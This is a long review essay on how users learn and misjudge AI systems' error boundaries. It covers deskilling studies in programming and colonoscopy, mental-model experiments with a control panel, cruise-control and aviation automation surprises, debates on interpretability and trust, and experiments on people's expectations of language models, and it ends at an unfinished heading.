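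A person who recognises a wrong answer may still be unable to produce the right one. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. On their own, Avery is right 80 per cent of the time and Blake 50 per cent. The AI system they use is right only 10 per cent of the time, but its explanations let both of them see exactly when. They accept its correct answers and solve the other cases themselves. Avery then scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 per cent, and Blake 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55 per cent. Both know the system's error boundary perfectly, so their scores differ only because of their own ability to do the task.

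### Bainbridge's ironies

If users need to know the work to supervise a system, it matters whether supervising weakens that knowledge. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate as much of the work as they can and leave the operator to monitor the machinery and take over when it fails. The operator then gets little practice at running the plant, yet has to run it in the rarest and most difficult situations. Bainbridge concluded that automation increases the training operators need.

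She also saw that the first operators of an automated plant could draw on skills they had learned by running it by hand, but that their successors would lack that experience. Her argument therefore predicts that experienced people will lose skills they no longer practise and that newcomers will fail to acquire them. These two predictions need different tests.

### Do newcomers learn less?

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how access to AI affects people learning something new. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without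 AI, on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

Programmers with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and those without it 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, the AI company behind the study. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but this makes little difference to the result. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, which was not statistically significant.

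The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin suggest that programmers without the assistant learned from having to resolve errors on their own. They ran into a median of three errors, compared with one in the other group. If Shen and Tamkin are right, using AI weakens the skill people need to judge its work. But their explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, and they did not vary how many errors people encountered.

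The trial measured learning over about an hour, with a quiz right afterwards, so it can't show whether the gap would persist for someone who used Trio every day for a year. Participants also had less reason to learn the library than they would in a job that required it.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested more narrowly whether people understand the program they have just made. They had 54 computer science students build a game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, while the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent built a more accurate game in less time, but did much worse on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations.

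When the students then added new features without the agent, those who had used it earlier did slightly better because they started from a more complete game. Balepur and colleagues found that this advantage reversed once they controlled for the quality of the first version, and concluded that poor understanding made the code harder to extend. That comparison is less reliable than the others, because the quality of the first version was a result of the tool. The experiment does establish that good work is no longer evidence that its maker understands it. Students who knew more about web programming built better games with the chatbot, but nearly all the students with the agent built good ones, so who understood their game was clear only from their answers to the questions.

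### Do experienced people lose skill?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Patients whose doctors find more adenomas are less likely to develop the disease later. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used AI to spot adenomas performed without it.

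The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a comparison of procedures done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced an AI system. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 patients after (22.4 per cent). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for other factors (odds ratio 0.69).

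Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the system arrived (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Doctors may have found fewer growths because they were busier. Fewer than half of the later patients had a procedure without AI, and these may have differed from the earlier patients.

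A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that tends to rise and fall with adenoma detection.

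| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The system helped inexperienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. The inexperienced doctors' rate of 36.3 per cent was almost no improvement on their starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients (odds ratio 1.03). Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, so the result is evidence against lasting learning as well as against skill loss.

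For experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This is consistent with a moderate loss of skill, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The Polish interval extends up to 0.89, however, so the two studies may not conflict. The Norwegian trial also had few doctors, lacked a comparison group that never used AI, and included three inexperienced doctors who performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

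The doctors' circumstances also differed, which may matter. In Norway, the doctors knew in the final phase that they were working without AI. The Polish centres routinely used the system for some patients but not others. A doctor who has come to expect a prompt may search less carefully when there won't be one, even though she can recognise an adenoma as well as ever. Her performance would fall, but her task model would be intact, so she would need a reminder to look harder rather than retraining.

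Evidence about experienced programmers comes mostly from their own impressions. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, 64.2 per cent of respondents named skill degradation as a challenge. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers report losing track of what their code is supposed to do more often when working with AI, but practically no change in finding and fixing bugs. People are poor at judging the decline of their own abilities, so neither survey can establish whether programmers have lost any skill.

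### Using AI without losing the knowledge

The average in Shen and Tamkin's trial doesn't show how widely people with the same assistant differed. The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of these people into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
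| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69 per cent, about the same as programmers who had no assistant. The 12 in the bottom three averaged 33 per cent. The two people with the highest scores let the assistant write code and then asked about what it had written, so letting it write code does not distinguish the two groups. Typing the code out by hand instead of pasting it did not help.

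These groups are very small, and people chose how to work. Those who already understood the ideas behind Trio may have been more inclined to ask about concepts, and would have scored well anyway. Anthropic acknowledges that the analysis does not establish that the way people used the assistant caused the difference. Testing that would require a trial that randomly assigns people to ways of working.

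Other studies show that using AI need not harm learning. *Repair as Representational Work* cites a 2023 experiment with 69 learners aged 10 to 17, in which access to a code generator did not harm what they learned. Chess grandmasters have also learned from ideas that researchers extracted from the game-playing system AlphaZero, which suggests that experts can gain new knowledge from AI.

Many professionals try to understand a task before they hand it to an AI. Nineteen of the 20 developers interviewed for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* said they did this with unfamiliar work. Six consulted documentation or other references, but 15 asked an AI for explanations. If the AI got the task wrong, they might have learned the same mistake they would later need to catch.

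## Must users know how the system works, or only when it fails?

Functional knowledge of a system is knowing what it does and when it fails, while structural knowledge is knowing the parts or steps that produce its behaviour. A driver who knows that her brakes grip less in the rain has functional knowledge of them. If she also knows that water gets between the pads and the discs, she has structural knowledge too. With an AI system, knowing the error boundary is functional knowledge, and a process model is structural. Players in Bansal and colleagues' game earned more as they learned when their adviser erred, although none of them knew how it worked.

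The argument that users need structural knowledge as well runs like this:

1. People who use AI systems meet new kinds of case.
2. A record of a system's past errors does not cover new kinds of case.
3. Knowledge of the system's process does cover them.
4. So users need to know the process.

How often users meet new kinds of cases depends on the job. A classifier that checks one factory's parts under constant lighting may receive nothing new for years, whereas people ask language models for things nobody has asked for before.

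Users can predict errors in cases they haven't seen if they turn the errors they have seen into a rule. A player in that game who has seen the adviser fail on small red and blue circles can infer that it fails on all small circles, and so expect it to fail on a small green one. This assumes that colour doesn't matter, which the player could confirm through more experience or by looking at how the adviser works.

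The conclusion also assumes that users have no other way to deal with a new case. A user who can easily check the answer, for example by following a drawn route through a maze, doesn't need to predict whether it will be right. An employer can also keep unfamiliar cases away from the system. Psychologists tested the remaining claim, that knowledge of the process covers new cases, on a much simpler machine.

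### Learning a control panel with and without an explanation

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) gave 40 people a control panel with a power switch, a selector, two push-buttons and four indicator lights. The goal was to make one of the lights flash. Half first learned how the device worked. They read that it controlled the "phaser bank", a weapon on the starship in *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the ship through an energy booster into two accumulators, and the selector determined which one supplied the phasers. They also studied a diagram and had to pass a quiz. The other half received no explanation.

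Both groups then had the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. They took a test straight afterwards, a second test in which the researchers invited them to take shortcuts, and a third about a week later.

| Measure | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 s | 270 s |
| Correct responses over the three tests | 80% | 67% |
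| Short cuts taken after a week, where one existed | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 s | 20.1 s |

The explanation cut training time by 28 per cent, but it took an average of 1,141 seconds to learn and saved only about 760 seconds over the ten procedures. Someone who needed those procedures only once would have finished sooner by memorising them. The explanation was worth the time only for people who valued accuracy or would keep using the device.

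The explanation also led to mistakes. Among the errors made by people who had it, 28 per cent were failures to press the firing button, compared with 5 per cent in the other group. These people had wrongly concluded that the device could not work. In one malfunction, a light showed that the main accumulator was working, so the fault had to be in the phasers and trying the other accumulator was pointless. Most people in both groups tried it anyway. The explanation contained everything needed to work this out, but a week after training, 11 per cent of those with the explanation handled this malfunction correctly, compared with 21 per cent of those without it.

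In a second experiment, ten students had to discover the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. Over their first two runs through the malfunctions, the five with the explanation tried an average of 8.8 actions each time, and the other five tried 16.9. Students without the explanation pressed buttons at settings where the wiring meant nothing could happen. Some decided that the device was random, or that the experimenters were tricking them. After enough practice on the same faults, though, the students without the explanation no longer needed it. By their third run they needed only 8.2 actions, about as few as the others had needed in their second.

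### Which knowledge helped

Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowing how a device works helps only if it lets the user infer what to do. They noted that few people understand the telephone switching network, but nearly everyone can make a call because the steps are few and obvious. They expected knowledge of how a device works to help when users don't already know what to do, as with a new device, a malfunction, an unfamiliar goal or a half-forgotten procedure. This supports the argument for process knowledge, but only for knowledge from which the user can correctly infer what to do.

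Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, separated the kinds of information that the starship explanation had mixed. He assigned 30 students to four groups. One group received the full explanation. Another received only the connections between the controls and the components, with no mention of a starship and uninformative names such as "pulser" for the phaser bank. A third read about the invented physics of phasers, including matter, antimatter and "energon rings", but not about the controls. The last group received no explanation.

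Students who knew the connections needed an average of 6.3 actions to work out a procedure, with or without the starship story, while those who didn't know them needed 21.0. Students who had read the physics averaged 17.7 actions and those who had read nothing averaged 24.3, but this difference was not statistically significant.

People therefore needed to know how the parts were connected, but not why an accumulator stores energy. An AI system can also be described at different levels. Knowing that an email labeller is a neural network trained on millions of messages is something like knowing the physics of phasers. It is more useful to know that the labeller uses the length of the message and the time of day, and ignores the meaning, because a user can then predict that it will mislabel an urgent one-line note sent at midnight if most such notes are trivial.

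A later experiment appears to contradict these results. In the doctoral dissertation *Communicating expertise in system operation and fault diagnosis to non-experts*, Staderman (2003) had 50 people each operate an on-screen version of the phaser panel with one of five displays. Staderman expected people to do worst with the simplest display, which showed only the panel, but they did best with it. They took an average of 25.59 seconds and chose 2.55 wrong procedures, compared with 34.23 seconds and 3.27 wrong procedures for those who also saw the diagram.

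Participants had the operating procedures on paper beside them, so they had little to infer. Kieras and Bovair's account would therefore predict little benefit from the diagram, but it doesn't explain why the diagram made people slower. Staderman suggests that the screen was cluttered and that the diagram conflicted with the panel, whose controls ran from left to right in the order of use. People who saw the panel alone may have formed a good enough model from its layout. The task was also so easy that almost everyone did well, so the experiment is a poor guide to difficult work. It still shows that a correct explanation can slow down someone who already has adequate instructions.

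### A formal test of whether a model is good enough

These experiments measured whether an explanation helped on average. In 2002, Degani and Heymann, in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, described a way to check in advance whether a particular user's model is adequate for a particular task. The analyst lists the machine's modes and the events that move it from one mode to another, then does the same for the machine as the user imagines it. The analyst combines the two lists and follows every possible sequence of events, looking for three kinds of trouble:

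- In an error state, the user believes that the machine is in one mode when it is in another, and the difference matters for the task.
- In a blocking state, the machine can make a change that the user's model leaves out.
- In an augmenting state, the user's model includes a change that the machine cannot make.

Suppose a simple cruise control has three modes: off, holding (it keeps the car at a steady speed) and standby. The "set" button starts it from off but does nothing in standby. Braking moves it from holding to standby, and "resume" moves it back. A wheel slip also moves it from holding to standby, without any signal to the driver. The driver thinks there are only two modes, that "set" always starts the system and that braking switches it off. Her task is to know whether the car is holding its speed, and to make it start or stop doing so when she wants.

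| What happens | Machine | Driver's model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The journey begins | Off | Off | They agree |
| She presses "set" | Holding | Holding | They agree |
| She brakes | Standby | Off | Blocking and augmenting state |
| She presses "set" again | Standby | Holding | Error state |
| A wheel slips while the system is holding | Standby | Holding | Error state |

After the driver brakes, her belief is harmless for the moment, because the car isn't holding its speed in either mode. But this is a blocking state, because she doesn't know that "resume" would restart the system, and also an augmenting state, because she expects "set" to restart it. When she presses "set", the system doesn't respond, and she drives on with a false belief.

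Teaching her about standby and "resume" removes all of these problems except the one caused by the slipping wheel. Knowledge alone can't remove that one, because even the engineer who designed the system would make the same mistake without noticing the slip. A light that comes on in standby would solve it. Her model would then pass the test, although it includes nothing about how the system measures speed or controls the engine.

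A less demanding task needs an even simpler model. A driver who only wants to be sure that the system isn't holding the car's speed before a bend needs just one rule, that after braking it stays inactive until she presses a button. The rule treats off and standby as the same state, and it is true whether or not a wheel has slipped. Whether a model is adequate therefore depends on what the person has to do with the machine.

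Real machines have too many combinations of modes to check by hand. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, review methods that search for combinations of system conditions and human actions that could lead to failure.

The method applies less well to an AI system's answers. It requires a complete description of the machine's modes, and nobody can write one that specifies whether a neural network's output will be right for every input. The software around a network often has modes, such as drafting an email or sending it. A designer could use the method to check whether users will know which mode the software is in.

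### When pilots had the wrong model

Pilots and researchers call it an automation surprise when an aircraft's automatic systems do something the crew did not expect. On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, approached San Francisco too slowly and struck a seawall short of the runway. Three passengers died. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2014 report, the pilot flying thought that the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically, would maintain his chosen speed. But he had selected a mode in which the autothrottle stopped controlling speed once he pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The aircraft slowed to 103 knots when it should have been flying at 137.

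In Degani and Heymann's terms, this was an error state. The Board attributed the pilot's misunderstanding to the complexity of the automatic flight controls and to shortcomings in training and documentation. It also criticised the crew for failing to monitor the airspeed, which was displayed in front of them. The pilot lacked functional knowledge of the system. He needed to know that the autothrottle would not hold his speed after he pulled the levers back in that mode, which he could have learned without studying the software.

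The Boeing 737 MAX accidents are a harder case. The aircraft had a system called MCAS that could push the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. On 28 October 2018, a badly calibrated sensor on a Lion Air aircraft triggered MCAS repeatedly. The crew did not know MCAS existed, but they switched off the electric motor that moves the horizontal tail, adjusted the tail by hand and reached Jakarta. The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. They countered the system more than 20 times but did not switch off the motor, and all 189 people on board died.

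A rule about what to do can be enough for someone who knows nothing of the mechanism, as it was for the crew that landed safely, but it may not cover a new kind of case, as happened on the second flight. Boeing's checklist was for a tail that moved continuously without a command, while MCAS moved it in bursts and paused when a pilot corrected it. A pilot who had read about MCAS would have had a better chance of recognising the pattern. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its 2019 final report that the lack of guidance on MCAS made it harder for crews to respond properly. The committee also identified other causes, including the sensor and a design that relied on a single sensor, so we can't tell from the accident how much difference knowing about MCAS would have made on its own.

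After that accident, Boeing told pilots which procedure to use. In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did switch off the motor, but according to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the pilots then could not adjust the tail by hand. The flight recorder subsequently recorded further electric adjustments, followed by another automatic nose-down command, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people. The crew knew more about the system than the Lion Air pilots had, but the design was so difficult to control once it had gone wrong that this knowledge did not save them.

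### Medicines nobody could explain

Critics of the demand that users know how a system works point out that people often rely on things they can't explain. Developers of early medical expert systems, which reasoned from written rules, wanted the systems to justify their recommendations. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) cites William Swartout's definition of a justification as an explanation of why a system's actions are reasonable in terms of the principles of its field. Such a justification required knowledge of causes in that field as well as an account of the system's steps. Neural networks can be more accurate than these expert systems, but they don't normally provide such justifications.

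London replies that medicine often can't supply explanations either. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and psychiatrists have used lithium for decades without being sure why it stabilises mood. Evidence that these drugs worked justified their use. He argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, being able to produce good results and verify them can matter more than being able to explain them.

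Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes a more general argument that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. He notes that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. He then defines trust in terms of a contract, which specifies the kinds of case the system will face, the tasks it must do and what counts as success. How far a person should trust the system is the probability that it will meet the contract, given the evidence about its behaviour:

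P(success on the contract | evidence)

The evidence can include test results, mathematical proofs or anything else that bears on how the system will behave. If a hospital has many cases like those the system will handle, it can run the system on them and estimate the probability directly. Shen therefore holds that being able to run the system at will is enough for trust. Someone who can't see inside a scan classifier can still find out that it classifies 97 per cent of that hospital's scans correctly.

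A simple example illustrates his claim that interpretability isn't sufficient. Suppose a system predicts whether a patient will return to hospital by adding two points for each previous admission and one for living alone. Anyone can see exactly how it works, but to find out how often its predictions are right, somebody has to compare them with what happened to patients.

As the Marvin game showed, an individual user can't tell from the average result of such tests when to override the system. Shen's evidence can include separate results for different kinds of case, which would help her more. But the tester has to choose those kinds, and knowing something about how the system works helps. This is a reason for somebody to know how it works, but that person may be the tester rather than the user.

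### Changed conditions and rare errors

The comparison with medicines is weakest when the system itself changes. Aspirin has the same chemistry it had fifty years ago, but a provider can replace a language model overnight. Shen treats an AI system as a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input, counting any random numbers it uses as part of the input. This holds for a model the user controls, but someone using one through a website typically controls neither the version nor the random numbers.

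Even a fixed system can meet new conditions. Shen distinguishes contracts on which people can test a system from those on which they can't, either because the relevant cases aren't available yet or because nobody has fully specified what the system must do. When people can't test the system, they have to infer its behaviour from indirect evidence. Shen accepts that interpretability can help here, since it can provide useful evidence from less data and work better with vague requirements. This concession covers much of what the argument for process knowledge was about. The remaining dispute is whether interpretability is indispensable in such cases or one source of evidence among several.

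Psychiatrists don't fully understand how lithium acts on mood, but they know that it leaves the body through the kidneys. So a doctor can predict that it will build up in a patient whose kidneys are failing, even if she has never treated such a patient. Like the students who knew only the connections on the panel, she doesn't have a deep explanation, but she knows the part that matters for her decision.

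Rare errors are a different problem, because a user may never see one before it matters. If a system errs once in 1,000 cases on average, and the errors are independent, someone who checks 200 cases has an 82 per cent chance of finding none. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 consecutive cases without an error. Those cases must also resemble the ones the system will face in use, and for a general-purpose system, nobody may know what those are.

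Users who know a system's structure can sometimes predict such an error. If an engineer monitoring a production line knows that her anomaly detector receives only temperature readings, she can predict, without any record of past misses, that it will miss a loose bearing that doesn't heat up. But she needs maintenance records to learn how often bearings come loose, and tests to learn whether the detector will catch an unusual rise in temperature.

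Process knowledge is also only as reliable as its source. Kieras and Bovair warn that someone who learns a wrong model of a device may do no better than someone without one, and may do worse. Shen adds that, with AI systems, people may not know whether to trust the explanation itself. If the engineer's supplier wrongly tells her that the detector also measures vibration, she will take the lack of an alarm as evidence that the bearings are sound, when she might otherwise have checked them.

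## Why do people misjudge what language models can do?

Most people who use a language model know little about how it works or how it performed in tests, so they infer what else it can do from the few answers they have seen. People judge each other in the same way. An employer who watches a job applicant solve a calculus problem assumes that the applicant can also add a column of figures, and is almost always right, because the two abilities go together in people. They may not go together in a language model, so a user can form a false belief about the model's error boundary from answers that were all correct.

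### How people generalise from one answer

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, describe how people judge each other's ability. People assume that someone more able is more likely to succeed, and that anyone is less likely to succeed at a harder task. Failures on easy tasks and successes on hard ones are therefore the most informative about ability. Suppose strong pupils correctly answer 98 per cent of easy questions and 70 per cent of hard ones, while weak pupils correctly answer 80 and 20 per cent. A weak pupil is then ten times as likely as a strong one to get an easy question wrong (20 per cent against 2), but less than three times as likely to get a hard one wrong (80 per cent against 30).

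Dreyfuss and Raux proposed that people expect AI to find the same problems hard that humans do, and tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. People got 67 per cent right on average and ChatGPT 3.5, an early version, got 82 per cent, but ChatGPT's results were not correlated with how hard people found each problem. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or a randomly chosen person, would solve a problem. For each 10-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, they lowered their estimate by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They therefore relied on human difficulty about half as much for ChatGPT as for a person, when they should have ignored it for ChatGPT. After seeing ChatGPT's result on another problem, they also revised their estimates most when it had failed an easy one or solved a hard one.

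A larger survey, reported in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), measured how seeing a language model's answer to one question changes people's expectations about another. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a language model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and literature.

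For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates. Its predictions suggest that wrong answers have more effect than right ones. The average probability that a person would revise her estimate was 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one.

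### Why a more capable system can mislead more

Vafa and colleagues imagine two systems that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Someone who learns that the first can only do arithmetic uses it for nothing else and never gets a wrong answer. Someone who sees the second do multivariable calculus may trust it with all of mathematics. If she asks it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, a third of its answers will be wrong, even though it is at least as good as the first system on every question.

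To see whether this happens with real systems, they compared eight language models of the time. They used BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs and scored how well those beliefs matched each language model's actual answers:

score = *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *b* is the person's estimated belief that it will be right. The weight α sets how much wrong answers count. A given α corresponds to a user who relies on the system only when she thinks it has at least an α/(1 + α) chance of being right. The table shows the scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, for four of the eight.

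| Language model | User requires 50% | User requires 90% | User requires 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst when errors were penalized most heavily. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger language models can give people false confidence. For example, people who saw Llama-2 correctly calculate an economic quantity became more confident that it would solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it got wrong.

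The table shows a small reversal. At the 99 per cent threshold, almost all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is close to the average of 1 − *b* across them. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people would have given its wrong answers about a 62 per cent chance of being right, compared with about 61 per cent for Alpaca's. The rescaling also removes the advantage GPT-4 gets from making fewer errors. The result therefore suggests that people can't foresee a stronger system's errors any more easily than a weaker one's. It is weaker evidence that they would suffer more errors overall with the stronger system. The result also depends on beliefs that BERT predicted from a single observed answer, whereas most users see many.

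### Systems with uneven abilities

People can do worse work with a language model when they can't see where its abilities end. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment in which some of 758 management consultants had access to GPT-4. On 18 tasks to do with inventing and marketing a product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced better work. The researchers designed another task, which combined a spreadsheet with interviews, so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. On that task, consultants without AI reached the correct answer 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.0 and 70.6 per cent for the two groups with GPT-4.

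According to MIT Sloan, the researchers found that even these highly skilled consultants could not easily tell which tasks GPT-4 would do well and which it would do poorly. The researchers chose the harder task because GPT-4 was weak at it, so the experiment shows what happens when consultants use GPT-4 on such a task, but not how much of their work is like that.

AI systems have improved, but their abilities remain uneven. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes leading systems as reaching expert level on many challenging tasks while failing others that most people find simple. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) argues that users' gains depend on whether they can find the areas where a system is reliable, as well as on its average quality.

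People seem to expect AI's abilities to be less uneven than other people's. In an experiment reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and estimated how many of each set of 12 another participant or an AI system had got right. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate as the people on each topic. Participants who never saw the true scores expected the AI to beat their own score by 3.0 points on average, and another person to beat it by 0.8.

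Other participants saw the true scores after every set but still expected the AI's results to vary less across the four topics than a person's. In fact, the two patterns were similar. When the systems and people they judged were highly accurate, participants still rated the AI about 0.6 points above an equally good person after 16 sets. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports a related bias with newer AI, in which people overestimate how much it helps with simple tasks.

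Sometimes, though, the difficulty of a task for people is a useful guide to how well a language model will do it. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models predicted the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences, and experts rated how difficult and how feasible each prediction was. The models were more accurate on the questions that experts rated as easier or more feasible, and the experts' ratings were a better guide to the models' accuracy than the models' own ratings. An expert's sense of difficulty can therefore help in one field and mislead in another, and users have to find out which applies to their work.

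### Carrying a belief from one task to the next

People may use the same chat assistant to correct their grammar, plan a holiday and ask about a photograph. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people form a separate belief about the system for each task. In the study, 240 people worked with a simulated assistant on ten cases of each of these three tasks, in varying order. The assistant was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel plans and 90 per cent on questions about pictures. For each case, participants decided whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the assistant's accuracy again.

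Participants carried their beliefs about the assistant from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated it at the end of one task, they rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Its true accuracy on the earlier task had no detectable further effect after controlling for that rating (p = 0.46).

Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational. That standard is strict, because a system that does well on one real task is often good at others, and participants could not know that the researchers had set the accuracy for each task separately. Some carry-over is reasonable, but it becomes an error when users assume that two abilities are more closely connected than they are.

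Within each task, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, which specifies how far new evidence should move a belief. Suppose a user thinks the assistant has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen four answers. One wrong answer should lower her estimate by 0.6/(4 + 1), or 12 points, to 48 per cent. If she moved half as far, she would lower it only to 54 per cent. The researchers inferred how firmly participants held their beliefs by asking how they would react to a right or a wrong answer, so participants moved less than their own predictions implied.

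These beliefs affected whether people let the assistant answer. When the researchers considered both beliefs together, a 10-point rise in a participant's estimate of the assistant's accuracy raised the odds of letting it answer by about 21 per cent, while a 10-point rise in self-confidence lowered them by about 14 per cent. Someone who had just seen the assistant do well on questions about pictures would therefore tend to give it too much of the grammar work.

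### Do strange mistakes put people off more?

If people judge AI the way they judge people, a mistake that no person would make should reduce their trust in a system more than an understandable one. Dreyfuss and Raux found this with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice about where in the car to fit the seat and advice about the best brand of baby food would both be useless to her, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

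In one experiment, 905 current or expectant parents saw real wrong answers from Dewey. The answers came from pairs that other parents had rated as equally useless, with one answer in each pair rated as more reasonable. Of those who saw the less reasonable answers, 39 per cent asked for a link to Dewey instead of to parenting articles, compared with 49 per cent of those who saw the more reasonable ones. Just 1.3 per cent went on to use Dewey, compared with 3.3 per cent. Parents had rated most of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so those who avoided it because of a strange mistake probably missed good advice.

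A later experiment, reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect on use. The researchers showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

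Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. They averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Difficulty also did not matter more after several errors than after one. The researchers designed the study to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so it could have missed a smaller one.

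Difficulty seemed to affect some beliefs. Errors on easy diagrams lowered participants' ratings of how useful AI would be to them (p = 0.036). In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's judgments of a tool depend on how clearly they can see where it fails, as well as on whether the pattern of failures matches what they expect. Calculators are nothing like people, but everyone knows what they can do. In this experiment the errors depended on the complexity of the diagram, and the pattern may have been about as easy to notice whether the errors fell on simple diagrams or complex ones. Dewey's mistakes followed no such visible pattern. This difference could explain why the two experiments disagree, though nobody has yet tested it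 by varying how easy the pattern is to learn.

The bids also changed little compared with the difference in performance. Going from one error in ten to five in ten lowers the expected reward from 45 cents to 25, but participants lowered their bids by only 6 cents. Caution or doubts about their own prompts may have kept the first group's bids down, but we would also expect a small change if people revise their beliefs too slowly.

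### Fluent, confident and human-like wording

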